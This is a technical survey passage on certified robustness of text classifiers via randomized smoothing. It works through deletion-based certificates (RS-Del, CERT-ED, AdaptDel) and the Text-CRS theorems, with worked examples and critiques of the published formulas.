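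The second number also makes the statistics harder, because bounds on several scores must hold at once. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample showing that halving the permitted error level is not enough when the same sample is used to find the two leading classes and to bound their scores. They show that dividing the level by the number of classes is safe, but with 1,000 classes this makes every bound much looser. They instead use a first sample to merge the rarer classes into a group, and then divide the error level by the smaller number of groups.

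The algorithm in *AdaptDel* divides the error level by two. It chooses the top class from a separate sample and takes the largest upper bound among all the other classes. That largest bound is at least as high as the upper bound for the rival whose true score is highest, so only the rival's bound and the lower bound for the chosen class have to hold. Dividing the error level still makes each bound slightly looser than the single bound that the majority rule needs. With two classes, the runner-up rule therefore loosens the bounds slightly without any benefit.

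*CERT-ED* describes the earlier method, *RS-Del*, as "limited to binary classification tasks". That is true of its experiments, but Huang and colleagues define the classifier for any number of classes, and their majority certificate applies to all of them. They left out the runner-up's score because estimating it is inefficient. *CERT-ED* adds a larger radius when the losing votes are divided among several classes.

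### Favouring one class

Malware authors want malicious files to pass as benign and have little reason to attempt the opposite, so a guarantee matters more for malicious files than for benign ones. *RS-Del* allows for this by subtracting a decision threshold η_y from the score of each class y before choosing the class with the highest result. With two classes and thresholds that sum to one, a class wins when its score exceeds its own threshold, and that threshold replaces ν in the radius formulas.

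If the threshold is 5% for "malicious" and 95% for "benign", the smoothed classifier labels a file as malicious when more than 5% of its copies look malicious. To hide a malicious file, an attacker must make nearly all of its copies look benign, but to get a benign file labelled as malicious, the attacker needs to change the result for only a few copies. The table shows the Levenshtein radii in bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5% for a malicious file and a benign file that each score 0.99 for the correct class.

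| Threshold for "malicious" | Radius of malicious file | Radius of benign file |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 134 | 134 |
| 25% | 268 | 54 |
| 10% | 440 | 18 |
| 5% | 561 | 8 |
| 1% | 780 | 0 |

A lower threshold also causes more false alarms if nothing else changes. A benign file with 6% of its votes for "malicious" would be flagged at a threshold of 5% but not at 50%. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues adjust the base classifier's own cut-off so that the smoothed classifier mislabels 0.5% of benign files at every setting. The stricter base classifier may also recognise fewer copies of malicious files, which lowers those files' scores and reduces the gain. Even so, the median radius for malicious files reached 582 bytes in their experiments.

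A classifier that labels every file as malicious has an unlimited radius for malicious files but is always wrong about benign ones. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same extreme case for a different kind of classifier with one sensitive class. Radii for the favoured class therefore mean little without the error rate on the other class.

Two of the formulas in *RS-Del* need care when the thresholds are unequal. One is the condition for more than two classes, which is stricter than necessary. Suppose there are three classes, and the favoured one has a threshold of 0 while the others have 0.1. The published formula requires the favoured class to keep a score of 0.9 after the attack, although equal thresholds would require only 0.5. In fact 0.45 is enough, because no rival can then score more than 0.55, or 0.45 after subtracting its threshold.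 The two-class formula,

ν = (1 + η_y − η_min)/2,

where η_min is the lowest threshold among the other classes, is valid for any number of classes.

For an attacker who can add and remove tokens but not substitute them, *RS-Del* always uses the radius for added tokens, which can be too large when ν is below one half. Suppose a file contains the byte 7 139 times, and the base classifier labels a copy as malicious whenever it contains a 7. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the malicious score is about 0.502. With a threshold of 5%, the published formula gives a radius of 460 bytes, but removing the 139 sevens reduces the score to zero. The radius for removed tokens is 128 bytes, and taking the smaller of the two radii gives a valid certificate. The Levenshtein formula is valid at every threshold and gives 119 bytes for this file.

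## Deletion rates that grow with the length of the input

A single deletion rate suits few inputs when input lengths vary. At a rate of 95%, a 40-word text keeps 2 words on average and a 400-word text keeps 20. Two words are seldom enough to classify a text, and 13% of the short text's copies are empty. Lowering the rate to help short texts would also reduce the maximum number of edits that can be certified for long ones, which could still be classified after more deletion.

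AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, makes the deletion rate a function of the input and extends the proof to cover varying rates. Their slides compare a six-word headline, "Money Funds Fell in Latest Week", with a 23-word report on South African interest rates. A deletion rate of 90% would leave 53% of the headline's copies empty, while a rate of 60% would leave only 5% empty. The example therefore uses 60% for the headline and 90% for the longer text.

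### Why the fixed-rate formula fails

The radius formula applies only when the original and the edited text have the same deletion rate. If the rate depends on length, inserting or deleting a word changes it, so choosing a rate for each input and putting it into the formula is not enough.

Suppose a spam filter uses a deletion rate of 80% for texts of up to 40 words and 95% for longer ones, and its base classifier labels a copy as spam if it has at least five words. A 40-word message keeps 8 words on average, and its spam score is 0.92. With a rate of 80%, the fixed-rate formula gives a radius of 2. But inserting a single word raises the rate to 95%, so the message keeps only about 2 of its 41 words on average. Its spam score falls to 0.05, and the prediction changes.

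Image classifiers avoid this difficulty if the noise depends only on the size of the image, because the attacks don't change that size. Huang and colleagues point out that Cohen and colleagues' certificate then still applies.

Robustness is harder to certify when the noise depends on the content of the image. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that several earlier methods that used such noise had no valid guarantee. They also derived how much the noise can differ between an image and its neighbour before certification becomes impossible. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, an input with a score of 0.999 can't be certified against any neighbour whose noise has a standard deviation below 95.3% of the input's own. For the larger images of ImageNet, the limit is 99.4%. With so many pixels, the noise level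 can be estimated almost exactly from one noisy copy, and the worst-case classifier can use this to treat the two inputs differently.

The deletion rate is much harder to infer from a copy made by deletion. Suppose the rate is set so that texts of 400 and 401 words both keep 20 words on average. Of the first 400 words, an average of 20 survive in a copy of the shorter text and 19.95 in a copy of the longer one, while the number varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of about 4.4. A gradual change in the rate therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, provided that the proof accounts for the change.

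### Weights that depend on how many tokens survive

The proof again pairs deletion patterns that keep the same tokens of the longest common subsequence. Let the original text x have n tokens and deletion rate ψ, and let the edited text x′ have n′ tokens and rate ψ′. If a pattern for x keeps i tokens, it and its partner for x′ have probabilities

w(i) = ψ^(n − i) · (1 − ψ)^i and v(i) = ψ′^(n′ − i) · (1 − ψ′)^i.

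When the rates are equal, v(i)/w(i) is the same for every i, and the earlier proof could carry all the votes over with one factor. When they differ, each additional surviving token multiplies the ratio by

ρ = ψ(1 − ψ′) / (ψ′(1 − ψ)).

For the texts of 400 and 401 words, the deletion rates are 95% and about 95.01%. The ratio is 0.975 for copies with 10 of the shared words, 0.950 for copies with 20 and 0.925 for copies with 30. A fixed rate of 95% would give 0.95 in every case. The score on the edited text therefore depends on which copies supplied the winning votes, but the defender knows only the total of those votes.

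### The worst base classifier as a knapsack problem

Let L be the length of the common subsequence. As with a fixed rate, the paired patterns must contribute at least

W = μ − 1 + ψ^(n − L)

to the winning class's score on x. Huang and colleagues look for the base classifier that meets this condition and gives the lowest score on x′. As in Chen and colleagues' method for masking, this is a knapsack problem, here with deletion patterns as the items, w(i) as their weights and v(i) as their values. The selection must weigh at least W. The problem is bounded, because only C(L, i) patterns keep i tokens.

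A greedy method solves it, up to rounding, by taking items in increasing order of value per unit of weight until the selection reaches W. These items are the patterns that keep the most tokens if the edited text has the higher deletion rate, and the fewest if it has the lower rate.

Suppose an attacker inserts "your" into "claim free prize", and the deletion rate is 50% for three-word texts and 60% for four-word texts. For each pattern of deletions from the original, the table gives the probability of that pattern and of its partner, which deletes the same words and "your".

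| Words kept | Number of patterns | Weight of each (original) | Value of each (edited) | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.0384 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.0576 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.0864 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1296 | 1.04 |

Because the score is 7/8, the selected patterns must have a total weight of 0.875. The greedy method takes the first seven patterns and leaves out the empty copy, which has the highest value. The total value of the seven, 0.470, is a lower bound on the score of the edited text. This is higher than the bound of 7/16, or 0.4375, at a fixed rate of 50%, because the edited text's higher rate deletes the inserted word more often.

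If the last group of items does not fit exactly, Huang and colleagues round the number of items down, which can only lower the bound. At a fixed deletion rate, this rounding is the only source of difference from the formula in *RS-Del*, and they say the difference is typically less than 10^−7.

The formula printed in the paper also omits a factor of ψ^(n − L) from both the weights and the values. The bound is still valid, because low-value items are selected first, so a smaller selection has a lower average value. But the bound can be lower than necessary when the attacker deletes or substitutes tokens.

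For a rival class, the same method works in reverse, taking the items with the highest value per unit of weight. As with a fixed rate, adding the edited text's unpaired patterns gives an upper bound on the rival's score.

### Finding the certified radius

With a fixed rate, substitutions are always the worst edits. With a varying rate an insertion can be worse, as in the 40-word example, so the certification algorithm has to check every mix of edits. If the rate depends only on length, the bounds for two texts depend only on the scores, the two lengths and L. The algorithm can therefore work with the number of edits of each type and ignore which words change:

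1. Estimate a lower bound on the winning class's score and an upper bound on the runner-up's from random copies of x.
2. Start at radius 0 and list every combination of s substitutions, d deletions and i insertions that adds up to the radius.
3. For each combination, set n′ to n + i − d and L to n − s − d, look up the rate for length n′, and compute the winner's lower bound and the runner-up's upper bound on the edited text.
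4. If the winner's bound is above the runner-up's in every case, increase the radius by one and repeat steps 2 and 3. Otherwise, return the previous radius.

The true common subsequence may be longer than n − s − d, but the pairing works for any common subsequence, so it is safe to use n − s − d. The paper's pseudocode returns the first radius that fails, which is one too large, but its text correctly specifies the radius before it.

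There are (r + 1)(r + 2)/2 combinations at radius r, so checking every radius up to 13 takes 560 calculations, none of which requires querying the base classifier. Huang and colleagues report that computing the radius takes less than 5% of the running time, and that classifying the random copies takes most of the rest.

### The AdaptDel rule

AdaptDel sets the deletion rate for a text of length n to

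ψ = max(p_lb, p(1 − k/n)),

where p_lb is a minimum rate, p is the rate that very long texts approach, and k controls how quickly the rate rises. In their experiments Huang and colleagues set p to 1, so a text long enough to exceed the minimum rate keeps k words on average, whatever its length. They choose k so that a text of average length has a rate of p_lb. For a minimum of 90% and an average length of 200 words, k is 20.

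| Length in words | Words kept at a fixed 95% | AdaptDel rate | Words kept by AdaptDel | Ceiling on edits with AdaptDel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 90% | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 5 | 90% | 10 | 6 |
| 200 | 10 | 90% | 20 | 6 |
| 400 | 20 | 95% | 20 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 98% | 20 | 34 |

The ceilings are for substitutions, which leave the input's length, and therefore the deletion rate, unchanged. Above 200 words, the ceiling grows roughly in proportion to length, at about 3.5 edits per 100 words.

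Without a minimum rate, the 40-word text would keep half its words and could not be certified against any edit in practice, and a text of 20 words or fewer would lose none. The minimum prevents this, but AdaptDel then deletes words at the same rate, p_lb, from all texts of up to average length. Any gain over a fixed rate of p_lb on these texts has to come from how the base classifier is trained. Across four text collections, the two AdaptDel methods increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average.

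### AdaptDel+: tuning the number of surviving words

A long review may need more surviving words than a short one, so AdaptDel+ groups texts into bins by length and chooses a separate k for each bin, instead of keeping the same number of words from every long text. Huang and colleagues used 4 to 17 bins per collection. They created bins of equal width, each with a minimum number of training texts, and then merged some by hand.

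For each bin, they take a sample of training texts, usually 200, and search for the k that gives the largest radius at which certified accuracy on the sample stays above a set level. That level was 40% for the Yelp reviews and 75% for the other three collections. Ties go to the k with the higher certified accuracy. To save time, they use only 32 copies of each text to choose the class and 256 to bound the scores.

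The method is golden section search, which compares two values of k inside an interval, discards the end next to the worse one, and repeats. It finds the best value if the results rise to a single peak and then fall, which Huang and colleagues say is approximately true here. For the bin of film reviews with 194 to 256 words, the search starts with a range of about 3 to 58 surviving words.

The base classifier has to be trained before these values are known, so Huang and colleagues train it on copies with random deletion rates between 70% and 99% and do not retrain it afterwards. Calibration took 8 to 12 hours per collection on one A100 graphics processor, but it happens only once.

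The results are somewhat noisy, and k does not always increase with length. A poor choice of k cannot invalidate a certificate, because the rate is still a known function of length and the algorithm looks up the actual rate at every neighbouring length. But it can make certificates smaller. If two adjacent bins have very different values of k, inserting one word into a text at the boundary can change the rate abruptly.

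### Rates that depend on more than length

Length is only a rough guide to how much deletion a text can tolerate. A repetitive spam message may remain recognisable after losing almost every word, while a film review of the same length may depend on one sentence. The bound for a pair of texts holds for any function that assigns a deletion rate to each input, so the rate can depend on more than length.

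If the deletion rate depends on the words themselves, two neighbours of the same length can have different rates, so counting edits is no longer enough to find the worst neighbour. Huang and colleagues give a general algorithm that samples copies of the original text only once but computes a separate rate and bound for every neighbour within the radius. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, a 200-word text has about 20 million neighbours one edit away and more than 10^14 within two edits.

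For images, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids such a search by using two smoothed classifiers. The first sets the noise level for the input and is certified to give the same level within some radius. The second classifies the image with that noise and has its own certified radius. Within the smaller of the two radii, the noise level is constant, so the standard proof applies. On CIFAR-10, this improved certified accuracy at three of the larger radii by 15% to 20% in relative terms over earlier input-dependent methods, but inference took about 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing.

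The same reasoning would work for deletion. A classifier smoothed at a fixed deletion rate could choose the rate for a second classifier, and the formula from *RS-Del* would give both radii. However, the fixed rate would still cap the first radius, so the combined certificate could never exceed that cap.

### Related methods in 2026

Later work has mostly kept a single rate or used masking instead. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies *RS-Del* at a fixed rate to decisions about which components of a neural network belong to a circuit, the part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour. Zargarbashi and colleagues also use a fixed rate in their text experiment. To reduce the computation that sampling requires, they replace the certificate with a check on a single random copy. The check may wrongly approve an input, but on average it does so in at most a chosen share of cases.

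*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) is closer to AdaptDel. It certifies a classifier of harmful prompts by keeping k randomly chosen tokens from the part of the prompt that carries its meaning and masking the others. The masked share therefore rises with length, as in AdaptDel, but no tokens are deleted. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) also uses masking or random replacement for the text part of its inputs. None of these four methods varies a deletion rate with input length, and AdaptDel still appears to be the only method that does so with a certificate for edit distance.

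## The Text-CRS theorems for shuffled words and perturbed embeddings

Certificates based on deletion count a moved word as two edits, whereas Text-CRS treats reordering as a separate operation. Zhang and colleagues build a smoothed classifier for each of four operations: synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. Each classifier has its own kind of noise and certified radius. Text-CRS measures reordering by position displacement, the total number of places moved, and measures most new words by how far their embeddings are from the embeddings they replace.

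### Every edit as a change of order and a change of vectors

Text-CRS gives every text a fixed length of n tokens by padding or cutting its end. It looks up the embedding of each token and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix w. The embeddings come from a pretrained model and stay fixed during training. The LSTM classifiers use 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe, a published table of word vectors, and BERT uses 768-dimensional vectors. A blank token's vector is all zeros.

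A second matrix, u, records the order. It is an n × n permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The positions of the 1s determine where each row of w goes. The classifier receives the product u · w. For an unedited text, u leaves every row in place.

The table applies one edit at a time to the message "claim your free prize online today", with n set to 6.

| Edit | Text after the edit | Rows of w | Places moved |
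|---|---|---|---|
| None | claim your free prize online today | claim, your, free, prize, online, today | 0 |
| Substitution | claim your free gift online today | claim, your, free, **gift**, online, today | 0 |
| Reordering | today claim your free prize online | claim, your, free, prize, online, today | 10 |
| Insertion | claim your totally free prize online | claim, your, free, prize, online, **totally** | 6 |
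| Deletion | claim free prize online today (blank) | claim, **(blank)**, free, prize, online, today | 8 |

Substitution changes one vector in place, while reordering changes only the positions of the vectors. In this example, "today" moves five places and the other five words move one place each.

Insertion both changes a vector and reorders the rows. Adding "totally" pushes "today" out of the six available places. Text-CRS represents this in two steps. First, "totally" replaces "today" in the last row. Then "totally" moves three places earlier, while "free", "prize" and "online" each move one place later. Comparing the two texts position by position would give four changed vectors. The two-step representation has only one, but adds a total displacement of 6.

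For deletion, Text-CRS first replaces "your" with a blank. It then moves the blank four places to the end, and the four words that followed it each move forward one place.

This representation of deletion does not fit a text that was cut to length. If the original message had a seventh word, deleting "your" would move that word into the last place, where the representation has a blank. The deletion certificate does not cover this case, but the insertion certificate can, because it allows any new vector.

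### Scores and noise settings

A random copy may have its rows shuffled, its vectors altered, or both. Zhang and colleagues write p_A for a lower bound on the winning class's score and p_B for an upper bound on the runner-up's. These bounds correspond to μ and μ′ in the certificates for random deletion.

The Text-CRS algorithm follows Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure, with the same 100,000 copies and 0.1% error level. It doesn't compute a separate bound for the runner-up, so the natural choice for p_B is 1 − p_A. The worked examples below use p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01.

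| Operation | Random change to each copy | Low, medium and high noise |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replace words with synonyms, favouring close ones | 50, 100 or 250 synonyms per word |
| Reordering | Shuffle words within groups | Groups of n/4, n/2 or n words |
| Insertion | Add Gaussian noise to all vectors and shuffle the whole text | Standard deviation 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 (LSTM); 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 (BERT) |
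| Deletion | Blank out words and shuffle the whole text | Blanking probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 |

### Staircase noise for synonyms

Some earlier certificates for synonyms draw every synonym of a word with equal probability. Zhang and colleagues object that this is unrealistic, since "excellent" is closer to "good" than "admirable" is. They rank each word's synonyms by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. The word itself has rank 0 and its closest synonym has rank 1. A copy uses the synonym of rank a with a probability proportional to

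e^(−εa),

where a smaller ε spreads the choice over more synonyms.

These probabilities form a staircase that descends on both sides of the original word. The distribution comes from differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2012) proves that, under a mild technical condition, adding noise with this shape is optimal among all mechanisms that give the required privacy.

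In an example with ε = 1, "excellent" has rank 1 and "admirable" has rank 4, so "excellent" is about 20 times as probable. The experiments use much flatter staircase distributions, with ε equal to 5 divided by the number of synonyms. A copy keeps any given word about 10% of the time with 50 synonyms, and about 2% of the time with 250.

The distance between two texts is the sum of the ranks of all the substituted words. The certified radius is the larger of two expressions:

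- log(p_A/p_B) / (2ε)
- −log(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε

With 50 synonyms, ε is 0.1 and the two expressions give 23.0 and 39.1. The guarantee therefore covers a total rank of 39, such as 39 words replaced with their closest synonyms or 13 words replaced with their third closest. The second expression is always at least as large as the first when there are two classes, but the first can be larger when several classes share the losing votes.

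Each step of the staircase changes the probability of a copy by a factor of at most e^ε. Substitutions with a total rank of r shift the distribution of copies by r steps in all, so no copy's probability rises or falls by more than a factor of e^(εr). The runner-up's score therefore rises to at most e^(εr) · p_B. The other classes together had at most 1 − p_A, so the winner keeps at least 1 − e^(εr) · (1 − p_A). Setting these two bounds equal gives the second expression. The first comes from using e^(−εr) · p_A as the winner's lower bound instead.

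This proof does not match the classifier it describes. The proof assumes that replacing "good" with "excellent" moves the centre of the noise one step along the ranking for "good". But a classifier that receives "excellent" draws from the synonyms of "excellent", which have their own ranking and may include words that are not synonyms of "good". The proof and the classifier would match if all the words lay along a single line and each word's synonyms were ranked by distance from it.

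If p_A is 1 and p_B is 0, the formula gives an unlimited radius. But if most copies of "excellent" use words that never occur in copies of "good", a base classifier that reacts to those words would change the smoothed prediction after a single substitution of rank 1. The proof sets aside copies that have zero probability under the original text, which are the copies that cause this problem.

### Shuffling words within groups

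For reordering, Zhang and colleagues divide the n positions at random into groups of λ and shuffle the words within each group. If λ equals n, this shuffles the whole text. The prediction stays the same for every reordering whose position displacement is at most

λ(p_A − p_B).

The radius grows with the size of the groups but cannot exceed λ. In the worked example, it is 125 places for λ = 128. Bringing "today" to the front of the message in the earlier table takes 10 places.

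However, λ has two meanings. It is the length of a group in the description of the method, but half that length in the list of experimental settings. In *TextCRS*, the method's code repository, Zhang, Hong and colleagues list 64, 128 and 256 as the values of 2λ. These correspond to n/4, n/2 and n, so the fixed text length must be 256. For a shuffle of the whole text, λ is then 256 under the first meaning and 128 under the second, which gives a radius of 251 or 125 places. Huang and colleagues use the first meaning when they analyse Text-CRS in an appendix to *CERT-ED*, so the radius in their analysis can be as high as n.

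Shuffling words within large groups reduces accuracy little on the tasks tested, because the topic of a news item or the sentiment of a review seldom depends on word order. On IMDB film reviews, BERT classified 91.5% of the test set correctly after ordinary training and 92.0% when trained and tested with whole-text shuffling.

### What the proof assumes about a shuffle

The proof in Appendix A.2 of the Text-CRS paper treats each word's position as a number and adds continuous noise to it, rather than using the shuffle just described. The noise for each word is drawn independently and uniformly from the interval between −λ and λ.

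Under that assumption, the radius follows from a short calculation. With λ = 50, a word at position 100 lands somewhere between 50 and 150. If an attacker moves it to position 101, it lands between 51 and 151. The two ranges overlap by 99%, so the move changes any class's score by at most 1/(2λ), or 1%. Moving several words changes a score by at most their total displacement divided by 2λ. In the worst case, the winner loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the lead disappears when the displacement reaches λ(p_A − p_B).

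Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021) had already derived the same radius for images in *DeformRS*. They certify classifiers against rotation, scaling and other distortions by adding noise to pixel coordinates instead of colours. Independent, continuous noise makes sense for pixel coordinates because a pixel can move by a fraction of its width in any direction, whatever its neighbours do, and interpolation fills in the resulting picture.

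Real shuffles differ from the noise in the proof. Word positions are whole numbers and no two words can share one, so if one word moves forward, at least one other must move back. The proof's noise also keeps each word within λ places of its current position, while a shuffle can move it anywhere in the text. If a 256-word text is shuffled within randomly chosen groups of 64, a given word stays in place with probability 1/64 and is otherwise equally likely to land in any other position. The next section examines whether the radius still holds for real shuffles.

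### Gaussian noise for inserted words

An inserted word can be any word in the vocabulary, so a list of synonyms is of no use. Zhang and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the embedding matrix, as Cohen and colleagues do with the pixels of an image. They also shuffle the whole text. The radius for changes to the vectors is the one for images:

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

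where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations under a normal distribution. For the scores 0.99 and 0.01 these numbers are 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is 2.33σ. This is 0.23 at the lowest noise level for the LSTM and 2.33 at the medium level for BERT. If all 100,000 sampled copies go to the winning class, the radius reaches its practical maximum of about 3.8σ.

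This radius is a Euclidean distance between embedding matrices. The combined distance of several insertions is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between each inserted word's vector and the vector it replaces. Two insertions at distances of 1.2 and 1.6 have a combined distance of 2.0, which is within a radius of 2.33.

The additional shuffling does not invalidate this part of the certificate, because the proof by Cohen and colleagues allows a random base classifier and the shuffle can count as part of that classifier.

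### Combining the two radii

An insertion changes both the vectors and their order, but each radius so far covers only one of these changes. The two guarantees do not automatically combine. A classifier might withstand either a new word at the end of the text or any modest reordering of the original words, yet fail when both happen at once.

Theorem 4 closes this gap for classifiers that shuffle the whole text, provided every order is equally likely. If the prediction is stable under a given reordering and under a given change of vectors, it is stable under both together.

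The proof in Appendix A.3 relies on a full shuffle making every word order equally likely, whatever order the text had to begin with. For a six-word text, each of the 720 possible orders has probability 1/720. Shuffling the edited text therefore gives the same distribution of copies as shuffling a text with the same new vectors in the original order. The guarantee for changes of vectors covers that second text, so it also covers the edited one.

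This argument fails if the shuffle mixes words only within smaller groups, because the copies then depend on the starting order. The insertion and deletion methods therefore always use a full shuffle, even at their lowest noise levels.

The insertion theorem requires both the change of vectors to be within the Gaussian radius and the position displacement to be below λ(p_A − p_B). But according to Appendix A.3, a full shuffle removes all trace of the original order, so no displacement could change the score. The noise in Appendix A.2, however, depends on where each word starts, so the two appendices describe different distributions.

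### Random blanks for deleted words

For deletion, Zhang and colleagues replace each word with a blank with probability p, then shuffle the whole text. As with masking, the blanks stay in the copy, and the classifier cannot recover the deleted words.

The distance is the number of deleted words, together with the displacement that comes from moving the blanks to the end. The radius for the number of deleted words requires two calculations:

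1. Find z_max, the largest number of blanks z for which the probability of exactly z blanks among n words, C(n, z) · p^z · (1 − p)^(n − z), is at most p_B.
2. Find the largest number of deletions δ for which C(z_max, δ) is at most p_A/p_B.

For most texts z_max is n, because a copy in which every word is blank is extremely rare. With p = 0.5 and p_B = 0.01, z_max equals n for any text with at least seven words. In a 43-word text, the average length of the news items in the experiments, there are 43 ways to choose one word and 903 ways to choose two. The ratio p_A/p_B is 99, which lies between these two counts, so the radius is one deletion.

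Taken literally, the second step would also permit δ = 43, because there is only one way to choose all 43 words. The formula makes sense only if we count deletions up from δ = 1 and stop at the first failure.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the radius shrinks as texts get longer. If the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies to the winning class, p_A/p_B is about 14,500. That is large enough to certify a 43-word news item against three deletions, but a 215-word film review against only one.

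The proof sorts copies by their number of blanks, although a base classifier can also react to which words are missing. A simpler argument avoids this problem and gives a larger radius in the example. Because of the full shuffle, copies of the shortened text have the same distribution as those copies of the original in which all the deleted words happen to be blank. This is the situation described earlier for removed tokens, so after r deletions the winner's score is at least

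1 − (1 − p_A)/p^r.

With p = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, this stays above one half for up to five deletions. The published radius of one is therefore valid in this case but lower than it could be.

### One certificate for all four operations

A defender rarely knows which operation an attacker will choose, and the four smoothed classifiers use different noise. Zhang and colleagues propose using the insertion certificate in this case. It covers any change to the embedding matrix within the Gaussian radius, combined with any reordering within the displacement limit. Every edit in the earlier table is a combination of these two.

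A synonym substitution counts as the distance between the two words' vectors, with no displacement. A reordering counts as displacement only. A deletion counts as the distance between the deleted word's vector and the zero vector of a blank, plus the displacement needed to move the blank to the end. An attacker may also combine operations, as long as the combined change stays within both limits. The specialised certificates do not cover such combinations. The staircase certificate, for example, gives no guarantee once a word has moved.

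The argument is sound wherever the insertion certificate is valid, but the general certificate can be much less useful for a particular edit. For deletion, for example, the specialised certificate counts each deleted word as one, whatever its embedding, while the general one uses more of the Gaussian radius for a word with a longer vector. In tests with published attacks, the general method had somewhat lower average certified accuracy than the specialised ones.

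### Radii in terms of words

Zhang and colleagues call their four radii "practical", meaning that a reader can translate each into an amount of editing. They contrast these with the radius of the substitution certificate CISS, which applies in an internal space of the model and cannot be translated directly into words.

For substitution, Text-CRS gives the example of a 50-word sentence with a radius of 200. An attacker could replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms and stay within this radius, since 50 × 4 = 200. With 250 synonyms per word and two classes, certifying this radius requires a score of about 0.991. With 50 synonyms per word, it cannot be certified, because the required score is closer to 1 than a sample of 100,000 copies can establish.

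A reordering radius of 100 means that the words may move up to 100 places in total. A deletion radius of 2 means that two words may disappear, but the certificate also limits how far the words may move. Huang and colleagues conclude that, with this limit, the certificates do not cover arbitrary insertions or deletions in texts of more than two words. The next section examines this result.

The insertion radius is the hardest to interpret because it is a distance between vectors. To make sense of it, Zhang and colleagues measured the distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours in each embedding space.

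| Embeddings | Radius | Neighbours considered | Share within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (LSTM) | 0.2 | 3 closest | about 7% |
| BERT | 2 | 5 closest | about 53% |
| BERT | 2 | 50 closest | about 11% |

Text-CRS interprets these shares as the proportion of random insertions that the classifier can withstand if the inserted word is among the closest neighbours of the original one. But the representation compares an inserted word with whatever it displaces from the last row. In the six-word example, "totally" would have to be close to "today", and in a text that ends in padding, the inserted word's vector would have to be close to zero. An attacker who adds a plausible word mid-sentence has no reason to choose one that resembles the last word of the text, so the shares probably overstate the protection against insertions.

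### Training with noisy embeddings

Strong Gaussian noise distorts the embeddings so much that training on the noisy copies may fail to converge. Zhang and colleagues use three techniques to help with this, mainly for the insertion method.

The first technique centres the noise in each embedding dimension on that dimension's average across the vocabulary, which is usually not zero. The second places a small encoder-decoder network between the noisy embeddings and the classifier to reconstruct the clean embeddings. The LSTM uses both techniques, which together raised its average accuracy on unattacked texts from 79.2% to 84.1%.

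The third technique, for BERT, is to train the model first with low noise, at a standard deviation of 0.1, and then train it further with stronger noise. On the film reviews, training directly at a standard deviation of 1.5 gave 50% accuracy, no better than guessing between two classes. Starting from the low-noise model raised accuracy to 84%.

The Gaussian radius remains valid with all three changes. Moving the centre of the noise shifts the copies of the original and the edited text by the same amount. The reconstruction network becomes part of the base classifier, and starting training with low noise changes only the base classifier's weights.

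## What the two approaches guarantee about word order and counts of edits

An attacker can choose where to edit a message. The Levenshtein certificate from random deletion counts edits regardless of their position. The Text-CRS certificates for insertion and deletion also limit how far words can be displaced, and one edit near the start of a text can move every later word.

Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of the *CERT-ED* experiments because, by their analysis, its certificates do not cover arbitrary insertions or deletions in texts of more than two words. This objection follows from the published formulas, but Text-CRS's classifiers are more robust to deletion than it implies.

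### Deleting a word near the start

Suppose a text fills all n available places and the attacker deletes the word at position j. Text-CRS moves the resulting blank n − j places to the end, and each of the n − j later words moves one place forward, so the total displacement is

2(n − j).

Deleting the first word of a 100-word text gives a displacement of 198. The certified limit is λ(p_A − p_B), where p_A − p_B is the winning class's lead. Huang and colleagues set λ to n when the whole text is shuffled, so the limit here cannot exceed 100, even if every copy gets the winning class. In general, deleting the first word gives a displacement of 2(n − 1), which is greater than n for any n above 2, hence the two-word limit. Deleting the first r words gives a displacement of 2r(n − r), which rises to 950 when five words are deleted from the 100-word text.

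This means the certificate cannot cover deletions at every position, but it can still cover those near the end. If the winner leads by 0.8 in a 100-word text, the theorem requires a displacement below 80 places. Deleting the 60th word gives a displacement of exactly 80, so the guarantee covers the deletion of any one word from position 61 on. Even a perfect score would not extend it to the first half of the text.

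The theorem also limits the number of deletions, and this limit can be stricter than the one on word order. With two classes, a lead of 0.8 means scores of p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. The published rule allows one deletion from a 100-word text only if p_A is at least 100 times p_B, and here it is only 9 times as large. A p_A of 0.991 would satisfy the rule and give an order limit of 98.2 places, enough for any deletion from position 51 on.

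The worst case in *CERT-ED* assumes that the text has no padding, but padding reduces the displacement for short texts. If a text has m words and the rest of its n places are blank, deleting the word at position j creates a blank that only has to move to position m, because all blanks are identical. The displacement is then 2(m − j), however large n is.

The table shows the order limit for texts of average length from the three collections in the Text-CRS experiments, with n = 256 and a score of 0.99, under both meanings of λ.

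| Collection | Average words | Displacement if the first word is deleted | Deletions allowed, λ = 256 | Deletions allowed, λ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 84 | any position | any position |
| Amazon reviews | 81 | 160 | any position | from position 19 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 428 | from position 90 | from position 153 |

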